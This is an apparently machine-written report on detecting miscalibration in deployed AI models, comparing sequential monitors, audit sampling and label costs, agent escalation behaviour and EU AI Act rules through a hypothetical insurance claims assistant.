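The tests so far suit a single confidence band. Ebrahim's test, EDGE, covers a model that gives many different probabilities. It sorts cases into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and calculates for each group

(bad outcomes observed − bad outcomes expected) ÷ √(variance expected)

If 80 of 1,000 approvals turn out bad when each had a stated 95% probability of being good, the excess over the expected 50 is (80 − 50) ÷ √47.5 = 4.4 standard deviations. EDGE then measures how closely the pattern across groups follows a few simple shapes, such as a constant shift, a tilt or a bend. The null hypothesis is that all the stated probabilities are correct. The test needs only four running totals per group, so adding new patients takes almost no computing.

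In simulation, a single EDGE test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, whether it was run after 10,000 patients or 100,000. After 2,000 patients, it detected 99% of models with a calibration slope of 0.8, at which predictions of 95% come true 91% of the time. That gap is close to the insurer's, but in the simulation the whole range of predictions was too extreme. EDGE would add little for the claims assistant, which states only two confidence levels.

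The grouping also makes the test less sensitive to faulty inputs. When Ebrahim exaggerated one input in a thousand, the false-alarm rate of a standard ungrouped test rose from 5% to 12%, while EDGE's was 5.6%. With ten in a thousand, the rates were 63% for the ungrouped test and 9.7% for EDGE. Grouping doesn't protect against wrongly labelled outcomes, which look just like miscalibration.

EDGE accumulates evidence from the first day of use, so good months can hide bad ones here too. Suppose the insurer has labelled 20,000 approvals that were 95% good, followed by 1,000 that were 92% good. The last 1,000 contain 30 more bad approvals than expected at the 95% rate, which is less than one standard deviation (32) for all 21,000. Tested on their own, the last 1,000 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number of bad approvals. Ebrahim therefore recommends restarting the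 totals each month or quarter to track drift. As before, repeated tests need a stricter significance level.

A monitor can also separate a change in the overall rate of outcomes from a change in what the model's confidence means. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will pay off early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, even if the model still ranks and spreads their chances correctly. Xu's slope test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether the right loans were repaid. Its null hypothesis is that the calibration slope stays above a chosen floor. A separate test tracks the overall level of early repayments.

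In data from 2016 onwards, the level test raised an alarm in January 2018 both for a model its developer retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The slope test raised no alarm for either. A further rule for detecting any change in slope signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019.

A slope test like Xu's would miss the wave of fraud that turned the insurer's "95%" into 90.5%, because the fraud would leave the calibration slope unchanged. The insurer would also need the level test, which would detect the drop.

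### Monitors that detect only change

Some monitors can't detect static miscalibration. The clearest example is PITMonitor, a monitor for deployed models from *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026). Its null hypothesis is that the relation between predictions and outcomes stays the same, whether or not the predictions are good.

PITMonitor turns each prediction and its outcome into a number between 0 and 1 called a probability integral transform, or PIT. For an approval at 95% confidence, one way to do this is to draw a random number between 0 and 0.05 if the approval was bad, and between 0.05 and 1 if it was good. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it is right only 92% of the time, 8% of the numbers fall below 0.05, which is 1.6 times the expected 5%.

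*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) builds e-values that test whether PITs are spread evenly, so it can detect this crowding from the first day. PITMonitor instead ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, however uneven the PITs are. PITMonitor bets that future ranks will cluster where past ones did, and multiplies the results into an e-process that allows for a change at any time. It raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%.

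An assistant that has been right 92% of the time at a stated 95% since its first day produces the same uneven pattern every month, so PITMonitor will raise no alarm, apart from the occasional false one. Farran acknowledges this and presents it as a design choice. But an insurer that sees PITMonitor described as a "calibration monitor" could take two years without an alarm as evidence that its assistant is calibrated.

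An error-rate monitor has the same weakness if it compares the model with its own past performance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) tests the null hypothesis that the error rate in use exceeds the original rate, estimated from a labelled sample, by no more than a set tolerance. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the current error rate that stays valid however often anyone checks it, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper confidence bound on the original rate plus the tolerance.

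The method is designed to ignore harmless changes. On distorted pictures of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered an alarm. But if the insurer measures 92% accuracy at the start, the monitor uses 92% as its baseline and won't raise an alarm because the stated confidence is 95%. Tolerances can hide later changes too. In one of their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas allowed an increase of five points, and uncertainty about the original error rate added about 2.5 more. With similar allowances, the monitor wouldn't alert the insurer until errors rose from 8% to more than about 15%, so it would miss the change during the storm season.

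Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of a baseline. If the insurer set a 5% error limit for approvals marked 95%, the monitor would test calibration in that band and could find the gap. The monitor can also track the Brier score, but comparing the score with a baseline would again treat the original gap as normal. It could also miss a rise in confidence, because the Brier score over all claims worsens by only 0.008 when the assistant marks half of its 70% claims as 95%.

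The table compares how the monitors would respond to the insurer's three-point gap, given enough labels.

| Monitor | Gap present from the first day | Gap that appears later |
|---|---|---|
| Running product | Alarm | Alarm, but slow after good months |
| Calibration CUSUM | Alarm | Alarm |
| EDGE | Alarm | Alarm if the totals restart each period |
| PITMonitor | Silent | Alarm, but it can miss late changes |
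| Error rate against a baseline | Silent | Alarm if the fall exceeds the tolerance |

Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same weakness in simulations of conformal test martingales, which also test for change by ranking new cases among old ones. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the evidence for it didn't grow. When 100 normal cases came first, some runs detected the shift, but many missed it.

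So a change detector is useful only after someone has checked calibration once. If the insurer first tests 480 approvals and corrects any miscalibration it finds, it then needs only a monitor that detects later changes.

### Slow drift and small groups

PITMonitor can still miss changes that build slowly or affect only some cases. Farran tested it on simulated streams with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after, and compared it with seven standard detectors at their default settings. One of them, ADWIN, compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the averages differ.

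| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting everything | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting everything | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN was faster in every scenario and gave a false alarm in 0.9% of runs, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on false alarms over an unlimited period. Four of the other detectors gave false alarms in over 90% of runs.

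These results don't show whether PITMonitor can detect overconfidence when accuracy stays the same, which is its main selling point. The model's predictions also got worse in these tests, so detectors that track errors could find the change. The gradual change was also fairly quick, taking 500 cases, which the insurer's assistant handles in about a day and a half.

ADWIN's good results may not hold on other data. *What Changed?* (2026) compared detectors on simulated streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of changes in one set. Two older detectors, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, avoided false alarms only at a setting where it missed every change in the set where ADWIN missed 60%.

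Slow drift is hard to detect with any of these methods. Suppose the assistant starts calibrated, its gap widens by a quarter of a point each month, and staff label 200 approvals a month. The insurer's running product would typically fall for the first five months, because the gap is still too small to count as evidence. It would reach 20 after about a year, when the gap is already three points.

Monitors that detect only change also gradually absorb the drift into what counts as normal, which makes it harder to detect. PITMonitor's signal fades as new cases join the pool it ranks against. A long stable period before the change also makes its bets slower to adjust, so Farran warns that it may never raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal test martingales responded similarly to slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless.

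Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel within a single band. Suppose two-thirds of the claims marked 95% are home claims, of which the assistant gets 98% right, and the rest are car claims, of which it gets 89% right. Overall, exactly 95% are valid, so a monitor that pools them would detect no gap. Valentin calls this kind of cancellation the worst failure for safety and recommends a separate test for each level of predicted uncertainty. That wouldn't help here, because home and car claims carry the same confidence. The insurer would have to divide the claims by type, and a running product for car claims alone would then raise an alarm after about 130 labelled approvals.

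In a milder case from the hospital data, Ebrahim's readmission model overestimated the risk for the tenth of patients it rated most at risk and underestimated it for many in the middle. Most of EDGE's evidence against the model came from this curved pattern of errors. A version of EDGE that tested only for an overall shift and a tilt didn't reject the model.

Biases can also cancel over the whole record but show up in particular periods, so *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting e-values against time for weather forecasts. A rising e-value marks a period to examine more closely, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

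Monitoring each type of claim separately takes more labels. If the insurer splits its claims into ten types, it can average the ten running products without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above 5%. But if only one type has a problem and the other nine products are near zero, that type's product has to reach 200 before the average reaches 20. At 92% accuracy, this takes about 660 labelled approvals of that type, and a rare type may not produce that many in a year.

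## Getting the records and outcomes that monitoring needs

To run any of these tests, the insurer needs to know how confident its assistant was about each claim and whether the claim was valid. The confidence is easy to record, but finding out whether the claim was valid usually takes staff time, and the outcomes that are easiest to collect can be misleading.

### What to record

| Record for each claim | Why the insurer needs it |
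|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before any correction | A correction can merge several levels into one, which makes it hard to fit a new one |
| What the software did | Separates claims the assistant approved alone from those staff decided |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Otherwise an upgrade looks like drift |
| Type of claim | Gaps in opposite directions can cancel |
| Why someone checked it | A random audit and a complaint are different kinds of evidence |
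| Outcome, and the date it became known | Recent claims look better if bad outcomes take longer to appear |

The insurer also has to ask for confidence in the same way every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked two families of models for their confidence again, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. The confidence scores moved by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and 4% to 9% of decisions changed when the threshold was 80%. If an insurer's staff reworded the prompt, the insurer could easily mistake the shift in scores for a change in the model.

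Smaller details can also change a model's answers. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a family of decision models that choose from a supplied list of answers. Shuffling the options changed 3.4% of the answers from one of these models. In another, merging two sets of weights changed 1.7% of answers through rounding alone. A record that gives only the model's name would not show either kind of change.

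If a vendor hosts the model, the insurer may not know exactly which version it is using. The insurer can keep a few hundred old claims with known outcomes and run them through the model every week. A sudden change in the answers or the stated confidence would suggest an update, and the insurer could check calibration on those claims straight away. This wouldn't detect a change in the kinds of claims coming in, because the test claims stay the same.

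Few organisations seem to keep such records. At one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, an attendee called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Rao and colleagues also note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. This is less of an obstacle for a calibration test, which needs only the confidence, the outcome and a few labels, not the text of the claim, although the person who checks the claim needs the full file.

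### Which outcomes come back

The insurer's staff already decide the claims that the assistant marks 70%, so getting those outcomes takes no extra work. These make up 400 of the original 1,000 claims, and the assistant was right on 74.5% of them, so it looks underconfident by 4.5 points. It is overconfident by three points on the other 600, which it marked 95% and approved on its own, but the insurer has no checked outcomes for those. If the insurer raised every confidence by 4.5 points to correct the apparent underconfidence, "95%" would become 99.5%, and the real gap on those 600 claims would grow from three points to 7.5.

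An insurer can't rely on complaints to find bad approvals, because a customer will probably object when a valid claim is rejected, but nobody objects to being paid for an invalid one. Suppose a third of bad approvals come to light anyway, for instance through later fraud investigations, and the insurer counts the rest as good. An assistant that is right 92% of the time then appears to be right 97.3% of the time, so its 95% confidence looks cautious when it is actually too high.

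The insurer can fix this with random audits, in which someone decides a random sample of automatically approved claims afresh, preferably without seeing the assistant's verdict. The sample has to be random because a clerk who picks suspicious-looking claims will overestimate the share that are bad. The insurer can still audit some types of claim more heavily than others. If it checks 5% of car claims and 1% of home claims, it should count each audited car claim 20 times and each audited home claim 100 times when it estimates overall accuracy.

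Auditors make mistakes as well, and for a three-point gap their mistakes matter. Suppose they wrongly reject 2% of good approvals and miss 10% of bad ones. For an assistant that really is right 95% of the time, they would record

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 6.4%

as bad, which looks like a gap of 1.4 points. Most of the extra comes from good claims wrongly marked bad. A second check of only the claims that the first auditor rejected would remove many of those mistakes at little cost.

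Checking every claim may be impossible. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. But the number of labels needed to detect a gap depends on the gap's size, not on how many claims the insurer handles, so an insurer with ten times as many claims doesn't need ten times as many auditors to detect the same gap. Using another AI model as the auditor would be cheaper, but that model may share the first one's mistakes.

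### What slow labels cost

The running product takes about 370 labelled approvals to detect the three-point gap. If the insurer audits 1% of approvals, the assistant has to make about 37,000 approvals to produce that many labels. At 10,000 approvals a month, this takes almost four months, and in that time the assistant makes about 1,100 more bad approvals than its stated confidence implied.

Auditing more claims shortens the wait but costs more in the months when nothing is wrong. A 95% threshold makes sense if a mistake costs 20 times as much as a staff check, because a 5% chance of a mistake then costs the same as a check. At 92% accuracy, each automatic approval costs an average of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 checks, which is 0.6 more than sending the claim to staff. The table is based on three assumptions: one new three-point gap appears each year, audits give immediate answers, and an audit costs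 the same as an ordinary check.

| Share audited | Audits a year | Approvals before the alarm | Excess bad approvals | Total cost, in staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 37,000 | 1,110 | 23,400 |
| 4% | 4,800 | 9,250 | 278 | 10,350 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 3,700 | 111 | 14,220 |

Under these assumptions, the cheapest option is to audit about 4% of approvals. If such a gap appeared only once every five years, the cheapest rate would be about 2%. The insurer can do better if it knows when a gap is likely, such as just after an upgrade. If it audited every approval then, it would have its 370 labels in little more than a day, after about 11 excess bad approvals, and could then go back to a lower rate.

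None of this helps much if the outcome takes time to appear. Some invalid claims may look fine to an auditor until a repair bill or police report arrives. A two-month wait adds 20,000 approvals and 600 excess mistakes at any audit rate. Raising the audit rate from 1% to 10% then cuts excess mistakes from about 1,700 to 700, compared with 1,100 to 100 if the outcomes were known immediately.

Early results can also mislead. If valid claims close within a week and fraud takes two months to surface, last week's approvals will look better than those from the spring. The insurer should wait equally long after each approval before counting it.

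### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence. This works for a calibrated model because its average confidence equals its accuracy. But for approvals the assistant marks as 95% confident, the estimate is 95% whether the true accuracy is 95%, 92% or 88%. The error in the estimate equals the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is what the insurer is trying to measure.

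Correcting the stated confidence first improves the estimate. If past audits showed that answers given with 95% confidence were right 92% of the time, and those given with 70% confidence were right 74.5% of the time, the insurer can apply those rates to this month's claims and get a reasonable estimate even when the mix of the two bands changes. But the rates come from old outcomes, so the estimate for the top band would have stayed at 92% through the storm season.

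The pattern of confidence can still reveal that something has changed. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then mixed in images of the tenth. Their monitor uses only the classifier's confidence in each answer. It compares the confidence before and after every possible split point in the sequence, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a limit. The limit rises over time to control false alarms.

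Such a monitor would detect one of the changes that overall accuracy misses. When the assistant starts marking half of its 70% claims as 95%, the share of claims in the top band jumps from 60% to 80%. The insurer handles over 500 claims a day, enough to detect a jump of that size in a single day without any audits. But the jump wouldn't show whether the assistant had become overconfident or the claims had become easier. The monitor also wouldn't detect a fall in accuracy while confidence stays the same, as in the storm season, or a gap between confidence and accuracy that was there from the first day.

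Steady confidence isn't good evidence of steady quality anyway. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment on two models that reason about images, in which researchers hid more and more of each model's reasoning before asking how confident it was. Confidence fell modestly as they hid more, then rose when they hid all of it. If the claims assistant behaves similarly, its confidence might hardly change when a software fault cuts off part of its reasoning.

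Another substitute for labels is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, but this misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Meyer and colleagues had two models answer each trivia question three more times. All three extra answers agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement was also worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement and 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

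### What an agent's escalations reveal

Some agents decide when to pass a case to a person without stating a numerical confidence level. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred how confident such agents seem to be in their own accuracy. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case.

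In some runs the prompt included a simple rule of thumb and how often it was right, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. These runs showed how often each model escalated at different levels of stated accuracy. In other runs the prompt left the figure out. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the figure and when the figure is 85%, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 85%.

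Inferred belief exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The models' average belief ranged from 76% to 97%, and their average accuracy from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with a belief of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overconfident by as much as 27 points on some toxic-comment decisions.

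The inference is indirect because it assumes that a model treats a figure in the prompt the same way as its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. For several models, the escalation rate didn't fall steadily as the figure rose, so one rate could match more than one estimate.

An insurer can't detect overconfidence from its escalation log alone, either, because a model's willingness to act varies separately from its estimate of its own accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B escalated half its cases at 56% accuracy, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so at 81%. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but was among the most reluctant to act. If an agent escalates fewer claims after an upgrade, it may have become more confident, more willing to take risks, or better at the job.

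DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a steady bias raises costs in either direction. The best threshold is

τ = 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a mistake)

which gives 95% when a mistake costs 20 checks. An overconfident agent acts on cases it should have escalated, and an underconfident one wastes checks.

Training can teach an agent this rule, but it can't supply the accuracy figure the rule requires. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt and compare the costs, after which it made almost every decision correctly, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. When they removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model used a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85% and usually too high. It still got about 84% of decisions right overall, but only 48% to 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as a check, which is where the exact figure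 matters most. An insurer that wanted to use such an agent would need audited outcomes to supply the accuracy figure.

### How many decisions a customer can automate

Jothi's work on Beveridge uses a measure closer to what an insurer wants to know than accuracy or calibration error. The evaluator sorts a model's answers by confidence and hands them over, most confident first, as long as at least 95% of those handed over are correct. The score is the share of answers handed over. The evaluator hands over answers with equal confidence together, since the software has no way to choose between them.

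| System | Accuracy | Automated at 95% correct | Automated at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 76% | 93% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |

Jev and gpt-oss 120B are almost equally accurate, but a customer who needs 95% accuracy could automate most decisions with Jev and none with gpt-oss 120B. The same customer could automate no decisions with any of the five general language models in the test. Each of these models gave its highest confidence score to between 23% and 67% of its answers, and fewer than 95% of those answers were right.

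The claims assistant would also score zero. Its most confident block is the 600 claims marked 95%, and 92% of those are right. At a 90% target, it would score 60%.

More than half of the 10,238 test answers came from a benchmark that Jothi generated, and the general models had little or no chance to reason before answering, so they might do better on another test. The measure also sets the cutoff using the known answers, and a cutoff that gave 95% accuracy on old cases may not do so on new ones. Finally, the measure covers only average accuracy. If the most confident half of the approvals are 99% right and the other half 91%, all of them pass at an average of 95%, but an insurer that breaks even at 95% would lose money on the second half.

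### Recalibrating on old outcomes

The insurer can use audit results to correct the assistant's confidence, but the precision of the correction depends on the sample size. If 92% of 480 audited approvals are good, the true figure could plausibly be from about 89.6% to 94.4%. The correction could leave an error almost as large as the gap it was meant to remove. More audits narrow the range, as long as the claims stay the same.

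A corrected model can still become badly overconfident on questions unlike those used to correct it. Jothi adjusted the Beveridge models' confidence using answers with known outcomes, and this worked well on most tests. On customer-support requests, a domain outside its training, Beveridge-Pro-C gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 80%, and 88.3% of those were right. Its expected calibration error was 10.5%, compared with 1.1% to 4.0% on the other tests for which Jothi reports it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, calibration training cut the error of one confidence measure from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. After training, the error on unfamiliar kinds was still nearly twice as large.

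*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests why. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The researchers then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct.

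For Qwen3.5-9B, the results depended on how closely the test resembled the training questions:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model was often confident in a wrong answer because it would have chosen the same wrong option every time. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science or medicine it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer.

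Consistency is still a useful guide, given the correlation of 0.81. But if the insurer trains its assistant's confidence on home and car claims and then starts selling travel insurance, the assistant could consistently misread an exclusion in the travel policy and approve those claims with high confidence. The earlier training would do little to flag the mistakes, so the insurer would need a new audit of travel claims before letting the assistant approve them alone. The models in the study were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones may do better on new material.

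### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Suppliers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a supplier could probably comply by reporting only the share of right answers, though it could also include a calibration measure.

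Article 72 requires the supplier to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance, but it doesn't specify comparing confidence with outcomes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, drops a plan for a binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and that guidance could still include calibration.

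The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 72 probably has little practical effect before those dates either. Its chapter isn't postponed, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed. Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period until their design changes significantly. A supplier that regularly swaps in a new language model could lose this grace period if a swap counts as such a change.

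These requirements might not apply to the claims assistant, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not handling storm-damage claims.

The report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers, but it imposes no duties. One of the main complaints is that companies have no trusted standards for monitoring a system in use. Workshop attendees said it was often unclear what to monitor. An insurer that wants someone to check whether answers given with 95% confidence are still right 95% of the time will have to do it itself or write the requirement into its contract with the supplier.
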